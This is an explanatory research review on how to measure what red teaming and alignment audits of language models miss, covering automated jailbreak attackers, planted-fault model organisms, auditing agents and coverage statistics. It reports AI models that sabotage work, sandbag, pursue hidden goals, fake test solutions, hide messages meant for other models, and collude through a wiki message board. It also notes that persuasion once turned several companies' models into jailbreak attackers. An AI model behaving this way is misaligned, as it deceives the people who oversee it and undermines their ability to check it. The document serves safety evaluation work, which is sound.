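The attackers also rely heavily on people. J2 depended on strategies written by human red teamers, and Anvil can start from suggestions. This dependence may be decreasing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from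 the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

That experiment was about repairing models, and existing benchmarks measured success. Red teaming has a similar advantage when people have already chosen the forbidden questions and decided how to grade the answers, as they did for Anvil and GPT-Red. Human ideas might still help widen the search, even where they don't raise the best score. Comparing Anvil with and without starting strategies could test this if the comparison counted the strategies found as well as measuring severity.

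### Attackers blocked by their own safeguards

Anvil works well partly because Anthropic can switch off the attacker model's safeguards. 智东西 reports that when researchers left them on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% at the first request. This protects well against misuse, since a criminal can't simply use the latest Claude model to attack another one. In 2025, by contrast, one persuasive conversation was enough to turn several companies' models into J2 attackers.

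The same safeguards hinder honest testers outside the company. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe an experiment inspired by Anvil, in which an OpenAI model spent 12 hours trying to restore a small open-weight model's safety training. They left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards, although biology is one of the areas where developers worry most about misuse.

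Outsiders can use open tools such as HackAgent, the toolkit behind *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, but they still have to find an attacker model that won't refuse the task. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Open-weight models are available, but the best are some months behind the frontier. An outside team that finds nothing therefore has little way of telling whether the defense was strong or its attacker was weak.

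Anthropic gives some testers more access than others. It gave the US and UK government testers who had models without safeguards early versions of new safeguards to try before release. Its roadmap also provides for exempting trusted users from the classifiers. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence.

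## What do models with planted faults show about missed failures?

A red team that finds nothing can test its attacker on a model with a planted fault. Researchers train a known fault into a copy of a model, give the copy to testers who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. Safety researchers call such a copy a "model organism."

The planted fault supplies the denominator that ordinary red teaming lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, especially teams with limited access or resources. Comparing two testers only partly helps. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with people covered 54 strategies that one side or the other had used, and a strategy that both missed isn't among them. With planted faults, the share found is simply

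planted faults found / planted faults in total.

Auditors can use the share of planted faults they find to estimate how many natural faults they missed, but the estimate depends on how similar the two kinds of fault are. Suppose they find 7 of 10 planted faults in a model, along with 14 natural ones. If natural faults are as likely to be found as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the natural faults and roughly six remain. If natural faults are only half as likely to be found, the 14 are about 35% and roughly 26 remain.

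### A hidden objective and four teams

Much of this work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), for which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and used it to study audits. The goal was to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models, which imitate human ratings and supply the score when a developer trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning.

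*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers trained an open copy of this model using synthetic documents, demonstrations of the behavior, and a form of preference training that discouraged the model from disclosing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the background story behind such documents. In the story, an invented Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry favor behaviors that users dislike, and invented follow-up studies confirm the result.

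Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its goal, and three worked it out. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit this partly to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that often have a recognizable topic. The teams inferred the goal from which components were active. The game shows that an audit can find such a goal, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

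The open copy shows how an auditor can find many symptoms and miss their cause. Its training involved 52 behaviors that exploit reward models. Shenoy and colleagues tested it with an introspection adapter, a small add-on they had trained on hundreds of other models with planted behaviors to make a model describe what it had learned. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviors (31%), compared with two without it. None of the answers disclosed that the model was trying to please reward models. All 52 behaviors belong to one failure region, and a developer who repaired the 16 one at a time would leave that goal in place.

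Auditors did worse in another game, in which the UK AI Security Institute's red team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. None of ten detection methods reliably identified these models. The adapter later gave a partial signal. With it, the sandbagging models described some form of sandbagging in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the fault.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

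People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three AI agents that can replay a game from scratch as often as researchers like.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Work out the hidden goal of the model from the four-team game | Succeeded in 13% of single runs and 42% of the time with many runs pooled |
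| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behavior that a researcher names | 88% of runs could tell models with the behavior from models without it |
| Broad red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations in parallel and look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviors |

The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In one run, the internal activity suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by asking the model. More often, the agent fixated on an early idea. An outer program that combined the findings of many investigators tripled the success rate from 13%. That gain is smaller than it sounds, since four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling may not have helped more because the investigators fixated on the same ideas,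 or because the outer program passed over correct answers.

A researcher had already named the behavior, so the 88% is not a discovery rate. The failures were also concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors, and rerunning the builder would probably help little with those.

The broad agent's 7 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%, and a person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged. A commenter on the post noted that the agents had found self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, but had missed research sandbagging and hardcoded test cases (faking a solution to a programming problem). The commenter asked why the agents had missed the more dangerous behaviors. A likelier explanation is how often each behavior appears. Attempts to form an emotional bond can appear in almost any chat, while faked solutions appear only when someone gives the model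 a problem it can't solve.

### 56 models and 14 faults

AuditBench makes it possible to test that explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each fault in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They report that without this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%.

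The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and finished every audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted fault.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
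| The same three, with a helper model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at once | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results of a broad sweep by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting methods were writing the start of the target's answer, having the target write the user's message, and having it continue plain text outside any chat. They helped only when another model supplied the variety. Working alone, the agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

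The best tool, text continuation in batches, led because of how the researchers had planted the faults. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model that learned its fault from plain text tends to show it when continuing plain text, and nobody knows whether natural faults show up the same way.

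Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest targets, but never as much as the batches of prompts. The hardest targets were trained on demonstrations and with the stronger method against confessing. On these, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest targets. Anthropic's investigator had depended on internal tools and a search of the training data, so how much a tool helps in one game doesn't reliably predict how much it will help in another.

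Flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding were easy to find by chatting. The faults that ordinary chat often missed were tied to a particular context, such as the loyalty to Russia, or a habit of hiding messages in text that the model believes will train other models. One fault, called Contextual Optimism, made the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic can't see it. When the agent had the target write users' messages in batches, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the fault in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

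Agents also missed faults when their tools gave them the evidence. One model grew peppier over the course of a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. For the model that hardcodes test cases, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents followed up with generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though they say this may become less true as agents become more capable.

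### Broad sweeps and sustained investigation

AuditBench comes close to a direct comparison of the two approaches. For the sweep, Petri turned 106 standard starting instructions into about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent could read the 50 most suspicious. Agents with these results did slightly worse overall than agents that only chatted, but they succeeded on different faults:

| Planted fault | Chat only | Chat plus the sweep |
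|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 audits | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

Agents in the second row had the sweep and could also chat as much as they liked, but those that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suspicions, such as self-preservation. The standard instructions mostly set up chances for sabotage, which few of the 14 faults involve, so the second row's result counts against this list of starting points more than against sweeps in general. The batches of prompts, which did best, also sample broadly, but the agent could steer each batch with a hint based on what it had seen so far.

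A sweep can also trigger a fault that its summary doesn't show. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's internal version of Petri held about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions, but its report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

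The summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging the scores hid it. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misbehavior and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.08. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, which made the saboteurs even harder to tell apart from them. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated audit would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

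None of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide from audits, which Treutlein and colleagues call the main limitation of their study. But their game included harmless models, so it could test whether the auditor raised false alarms. In AuditBench, by contrast, every model has a fault, and the agent is instructed to find one.

### Is the planted fault really there?

Planted faults give a reliable measure of how many faults an audit misses only if the models actually have them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, with Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its fault on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only seven passed. An auditor who found five faults, all in those seven models, would have found 38% of the 13 planted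 faults but 71% of the faults that show reliably.

AuditBench's main results use Llama models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 show their planted faults more than ordinary Llama does. A model can meet that standard and still seldom misbehave, so some of the misses may come from audits of such models.

Some of the models also had a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behavior and found that in 20.3% of them the target continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this to errors in the data for the stronger method against confessing, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. The figures given here are the corrected ones. An agent whose job is to name one planted behavior has little reason to report anything else, and it took a separate scan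 to identify this fault even though it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their planted faults may be too easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity.

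Success in reading the quirks varied widely with how they were planted. The most realistic method blends the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterward, and this often made the quirk harder to read. Quirks that one model had learned from another model's answers were usually harder still. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current planted faults are doubtful stand-ins for natural ones. They studied internal tools on models with only about a billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that conversation would also miss realistic faults more often.

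Planting can also make a fault unrealistically hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 80 of the 720 models in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool for inspecting a model's internals, recovered more of the hidden rule in models that regained more of their general ability. An auditor who fails on a damaged model may therefore do better on an undamaged one.

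Results also depend on what the model says about itself. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to explain their rule honestly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the most helpful tools added 3 to 5 percentage points. If the target confesses readily, the game mostly measures that tendency, which is why it is so important that AuditBench trains its models not to confess.

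Auditors may also have too much information about what they are looking for. Anthropic developed its investigator on the same game it used for testing, and says this may make the results unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Both audits also started from the knowledge that there was something to find, which a developer checking a new model doesn't have.

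The researchers' main reply is to use a variety of planted faults. Nobody knows which kind best resembles the faults of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds and distrusting one that works on only a few. Wang and colleagues propose planting more plausible faults. They trained models to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, treat young patients more aggressively and give Asian patients lower doses, all biases that a medical model might pick up from ordinary data. Anthropic also points out that its agents have found notable behaviors in real Claude models that nobody had planted. This shows that the agents can find natural faults, but not what share of them they find.

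*How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark that uses a real incident instead of planted faults. It gives agents the evidence from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents colluded through a message board on a wiki, and checks how much of the original investigation they can reproduce. The best models recovered up to 51% of the listed findings, and did better with more time. The score covers only what the original investigators found, so it doesn't measure whether agents can find anything those investigators missed. OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from a company's internal use of its own agents, even when the researchers altered the data to make the swarm look like Anthropic's.

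## How can coverage be measured when the faults are unknown?

An ordinary model has no planted faults, so testers don't know the total number of faults and can't calculate what share they found. They can still describe what their attacks reached and estimate what they missed from how often the same attack families recur.

### Describing what a test reached

The easiest measure of coverage is the number of harm categories with at least one successful attack. It is a poor measure of failure regions, because one disguise might work in all ten categories in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Counting filled grid cells has a similar problem, since the search on GPT-5-Mini filled most of its grid without finding a serious failure.

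The average distance in meaning between attacks, which Tava measured, can also mislead, because it can be higher for an attacker that uses two families of attacks than for one that uses ten. Suppose the first attacker splits its attempts evenly between two families that are a distance of 1 apart, and the second splits its attempts evenly among ten families that are 0.4 apart from one another. Ignoring differences within a family, two random attacks by the first attacker are 0.5 apart on average, and two by the second are 0.36 apart.

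Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, combine several measures. They start from 14 written safety policies, such as one on defamation, instead of a list of forbidden requests. An attacker model reads a policy and writes 20,000 prompts meant to make the target break it. The target answers each prompt five times, and a prompt succeeds only if a judge model finds all five answers unsafe. The attacker then gets four scores:

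- Success is the share of prompts that succeed, averaged over the policies.
- Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of prompts succeed, not counting near-copies.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successes per policy.
- Fidelity is a measure of realism. A small language model trained on real users' messages rates how surprising each text is, and the score divides the figure for real messages by the figure for the attacks. A score of 1 means the attacks are as predictable as real messages.

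These are the results against Llama 3.1 8B, in English:

| Attacker | Success | Policies covered | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 9 of 14 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 56.2% | 13 of 14 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successful prompts, with similar ones removed | 52.5% | 12 of 14 | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, with extra training on realistic prompts | 48.4% | 12 of 14 | 321 | 0.506 |

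Training the attacker simply to succeed more than doubled its success rate and extended its attacks to four policies beyond the nine in its training examples. But its attacks covered fewer topics and sounded less like real users. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics, while the attacks covered one fewer policy and succeeded about four percentage points less often. That seems worthwhile for most testing purposes.

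Each of the four scores still leaves something out. A policy counts as uncovered if 9% of prompts succeed on it, even though that means 1,800 prompts each drew five unsafe answers in a row. The five-in-a-row rule also misses unreliable failures, since a prompt that works half the time passes it only 3% of the time. The diversity score counts topics, so an attacker that uses the same cover story for 300 topics scores 300.

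Measured coverage still depends on the unit counted. The untrained attacker covered nine of 14 policies on Llama 3.1 8B, but on the closely related Llama 3 8B it scored 100% on HarmBench. That test counts a request as reached if any of the attacker's 30 best prompts works.

Hu and colleagues also ran a test that gives some evidence of what the search had missed. They retrained the target to refuse the attacks, retrained the attacker against the new target, and then repeated both steps. The attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics fell only from 321 to 306. If the first round had reached most failure regions and the repairs had worked, later rounds should have found much less. We can't tell from this result whether the search missed a lot or the repairs didn't generalize.

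### What would the same attacker find next?

Suppose an automated attacker has made 200 successful attacks, which testers sort into 40 families. Eight families contain only one attack each, and four contain exactly two. How likely is the next successful attack to belong to a new family?

Take away one of the 200 successes at random and check whether its family still appears among the other 199. For exactly eight of the 200 it doesn't. That share, 4%, is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass:

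missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of successes and f₁ is the number of families found once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. At 4%, the attacker should produce about one new family in its next 25 successes. The estimate is rough, because it depends on so few families. Its standard error is about

√(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n)/n,

where f₂ is the number of families found twice. Here that comes to 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 8%.

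The missing mass is a probability, and testers may also want to know how many families are missing. Chao1, an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984, gives a lower estimate:

total families ≈ families found + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 64/8 = 48.

The formula comes from a simple case in which all the rare families are equally likely and each turns up λ times on average in a test of this size. The numbers of rare families found zero times, once and twice are in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In the example λ is 1, so each of the eight missing families would account for about one success in 200. Together they would account for 4% of successes, which agrees with the Good–Turing estimate.

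If the rare families aren't equally likely, the formula underestimates how many are missing, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the attacker could also produce 100 other families, each once in 100,000 successes. There is an 82% chance that none would appear among 200 successes, so the estimate would probably stay at 48 even though the true number was near 150. The missing mass would hardly change, because the 100 families together account for only 0.1% of successes.

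*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered one question about oil producers 15 times. Its answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once. Good–Turing estimates the missing mass at 20%, close to the 21% that the example takes as the truth. Chao1 estimates that there are 2.25 unseen meanings, but the example assumes there are 21. The "truth" is partly an assumption, and these were ordinary answers, not attacks. Still, the example shows that a sample can give a good estimate of the missing mass and a very poor one of the number of missing items.

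Chao1 is also unstable on small samples. In the example with 40 families, the estimate would rise from 48 to 53.5 if one of the families found twice had been found only once, and would fall to 44.9 if one of those found once had been found twice. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a small-sample correction that moves the estimate of the missing mass toward 50% when single finds dominate. In their 15-answer example, it raises the estimate only from 20% to 20.4%.

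The main limitation is that both estimates describe only what the same attacker, used in the same way, could still find. An attacker that sends single messages will never find a failure that takes a long conversation, and collecting more single-message successes won't reveal that such failures exist. Coverage can therefore be very low even when the missing mass is 4%.

If an attacker narrows during training, the coverage estimate can improve even as the testing gets worse. Once the attacker finds only two families, each dozens of times, no family appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Telling the attacker to avoid earlier topics, which Hu and colleagues tried as a way to increase diversity, pushes the estimate up by artificially creating single finds. For a meaningful estimate, testers should stop training the attacker, run it in separate sessions that share no memory,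 and count one success per session.

### Species, software and users

Böhme applied this kind of reasoning to fuzzing in 2018, in a framework called STADS ("Software Testing As Discovery of Species"). A biologist can estimate how many species live in a forest by sampling it. In STADS, the fuzzer's inputs are the samples and the parts of the program they reach are the species. One input can reach many parts, so testers usually group inputs into units, such as everything the fuzzer ran in 15 minutes, and record which parts each unit reached.

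Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a large program any input could reach. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a test of 12 estimators but report no results. They would generate 100 programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, whose reachable code is known. On 32 real programs, they would change the length of the sampling unit, say from 15 minutes to 60, and check that the estimates stay the same, as they should because the choice of unit is arbitrary. A 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues applied a similar check to a related problem in software testing and, according to Liyanage and colleagues, found the estimators unreliable.

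Red teams could run the same check on their own logs with little extra work, by grouping successes once by session and once by day. If the two groupings give widely different estimates of the total, neither estimate should be trusted much.

Liyanage and colleagues also mention earlier work which found that testers can tell fairly reliably when to stop fuzzing, even though early estimates of the total may be inaccurate. They can stop once at least as many items have turned up twice as have turned up once. In the 40-family example, four families have turned up twice and eight have turned up once, so the attacker should keep going.

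The meaning of the missing mass also depends on who does the sampling. The faults that a fuzzer or an automated attacker finds reflect its own random choices. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies f₁/n to reports from beta testers, which weights each defect by how many users run into it. If the 200 successes were failures that ordinary users had met, we would expect about 4% of the failures they meet next to be of a new kind. This is a share of failures rather than conversations, so if 1% of conversations contain a failure, about 0.04% contain a new kind.

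Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate matched or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who runs one beta test of that size therefore has an almost even chance of getting an estimate that is too low. With 100 reports, the estimate matched or exceeded the true value in 89% of samples.

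The bound also applies only to the version that people tested. If a developer repairs a common defect before release, users who would have got stuck there will go further and may encounter new defects. This problem is worse for language models, because retraining a model to fix one behavior can change others.

Seeing a failure once is often not enough to fix it, because a single example gives testers little to check a repair against. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore measures the total probability of everything seen fewer than τ times, for a τ the tester chooses. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. With τ = 2, the Good–Turing estimate is (f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 8% in the 40-family example.

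Pal and colleagues tried the measure on motion data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions. With τ = 5, the blind spot was about 95% in both, which they take as a sign that the problem is general. But the figure depends heavily on how finely the categories divide the data. In one dataset, splitting 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 categories and a larger blind spot. With fine enough categories, every observation is unique and the blind spot is 100%. They also calculated their results from raw frequencies, which give anything that never occurred a probability of zero, so the 95% is the share of observations in categories with fewer than five observations.

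The missing mass also depends on how testers group attacks into families. It stays near 100% if they treat every new wording as a new family, and soon falls to zero if they sort everything into "role-play" and "other." Testers should set their sorting rules before they look at the results.

### Comparing two testers' lists

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of attack families. If the first tester found n₁ families, the second found n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

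n₁ × n₂/m.

In Anthropic's comparison of sampled attacks, people used 48 strategy clusters and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common, so people found 83% of Anvil's clusters. If Anvil's clusters are a fair sample of all clusters, people also found about 83% of the total, which would then be about 48 × 36/30 = 57.6. People and Anvil together used 54, so about four would be missing. Allowing for chance, the total could be from 54 to about 62.

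That estimate is probably too low, because people and Anvil are likely to find the same things easy. Suppose there are 100 families, and two testers each have a 90% chance of finding any one of the 50 easy families and a 10% chance of finding any one of the 50 hard ones. Each tester then finds about 50 families, 41 of them in common. The formula gives 50 × 50/41, or about 61. Together the testers have found about 59 families, so the formula implies that two are missing when about 41 are.

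Claude has read about many published jailbreaks, and every starting strategy that a researcher gives Anvil adds to the overlap without showing how many families are left to find. If the testers instead divided the work and each avoided the areas the other covered, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out any family that neither tester could find.

Sorting errors also affect the estimate. Suppose Claude had split three shared strategies, putting the human version of each in one cluster and Anvil's version in another. Merging each pair leaves both lists the same length but raises the overlap from 30 to 33 and reduces the number of clusters seen to 51. The estimated total becomes 52.4, so only about one cluster is missing.

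A third tester with different habits would help check the low estimate. If a model from another company made a list and most of its families were already among the 54, the estimate would be more believable. A dozen new families would show that it was wrong.

### When a test finds no failures

All these estimates need successes to count. When there are none, testers can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Since it takes about 3/p independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability p, the limit after n clean attempts is

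p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may not be very reassuring, since a chatbot that gets ten million similar requests a week could still fail up to 10,000 times.

If the scorer catches only 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 5/n. The attempts must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 seed requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. The rule applies only to requests like those in the test, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who deliberately tries something else.

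In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close a model comes to giving harmful answers, even when a test finds none. A query that draws a safe answer may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This takes one pass through the model, whereas ordinary sampling might take millions of tries.

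The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ cn^(−k),

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that about one query in n exceeds, and c and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test, then extend the curve. Say the worst query in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of drawing the harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly have looked clean.

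One test of this method used Claude models from 2024 and automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which extrapolated from all the queries instead of the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A smaller, more realistic test sampled full answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

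They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because tiny chances add up over very many queries.

The forecasts assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test. They also assume that attackers don't adapt, which is false of jailbreakers, so the method suits accidents and clumsy misuse better than determined attacks. Someone also has to name the harmful behavior in advance. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models answer billions of queries.

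### What has been tried on language models

Much of this statistical work comes from ecology and software testing, and very little of it has been checked on attacks against language models.

| Method | What it estimates | Where the studies tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and topic counts | Nothing beyond what the test reached | Attacks on several language models (Hu and colleagues) |
| Good–Turing and Chao1 | Chance that the next find is new, and a lower estimate of the total | One question put to a language model 15 times (Vipulanandan and colleagues) |
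| STADS estimators | Parts of a program that a fuzzer could reach | Ordinary software |
| Upper bound on undiscovered defects | Chance that users meet a new defect | Simulated defects (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas) |
| Blind-spot mass | Probability of rarely seen situations | Wearable sensors and hospital admissions (Pal and colleagues) |
| Capture–recapture | Total families that two testers could find | Possible with the lists from people and Anvil, but nobody knows the true total |
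| Rare-behavior forecasts | Danger of the worst query at larger scale | Claude models from 2024 (Jones and colleagues) |

Planted faults could fill part of this gap. Researchers could train 30 different faults into one model, let an attacker find some of them, and see how close the Chao1 estimate comes to 30. They could then add a second attacker that had learned from the same examples as the first, and measure how far the capture–recapture estimate falls below 30.

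### Dividing a testing budget

Even rough estimates can help a team decide what to pay for next. The useful figure is the cost of the next new family, which a team can estimate separately for each method:

cost per new family ≈ cost per success ÷ (f/n),

where n is the method's number of successes, and f is the number of families that it found once and that no other method has found. The second condition matters because a family that is new to the script may be old news to the experts.

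Suppose each success from the script in the 40-family example costs $1.50, including the cost of sorting it into a family. In 200 successes, the script found eight families exactly once, and the experts had already found six of them. The other two give an estimated 1% chance that the script's next success will belong to a family new to the team, so the next new family should cost about $150. The experts' successes cost $200 each. Five of their 12 successes belong to families that they found only once and the script never found, so their next new family should cost about $480. The team should put more money into the script for now. If the script reaches 2,000 successes and still has only two families that it found once and the experts never found, its next new family will cost about $1,500, and the money should go to the experts.

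These figures are very uncertain. Two in 200 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the script's cost could be anywhere from about $40 to over $1,200. A team would be wise to keep perhaps a fifth of its budget on whichever method is behind and to update the figures often. It should also give serious failures more weight, because otherwise the cheapest way to improve the figures will be to collect trivial failures.

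Jones and colleagues tested a similar idea with a cheap model and an expensive one that could both write queries. They used small samples from each to forecast which would find the more dangerous query for the same money. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They were looking for the single worst query, so the result doesn't show that forecasts can identify the cheapest source of new families.

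When a method stops finding anything new, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the missing mass. If the last 500 successes from an unchanged attacker contained no new family, the missing mass for that attacker is probably below 0.6%. The team should publish that figure with its rules for sorting successes into families and a list of everything the test left out. For example, the team might have tested only single messages in English, with no access to tools, and used a scorer that had no category for bad medical advice.
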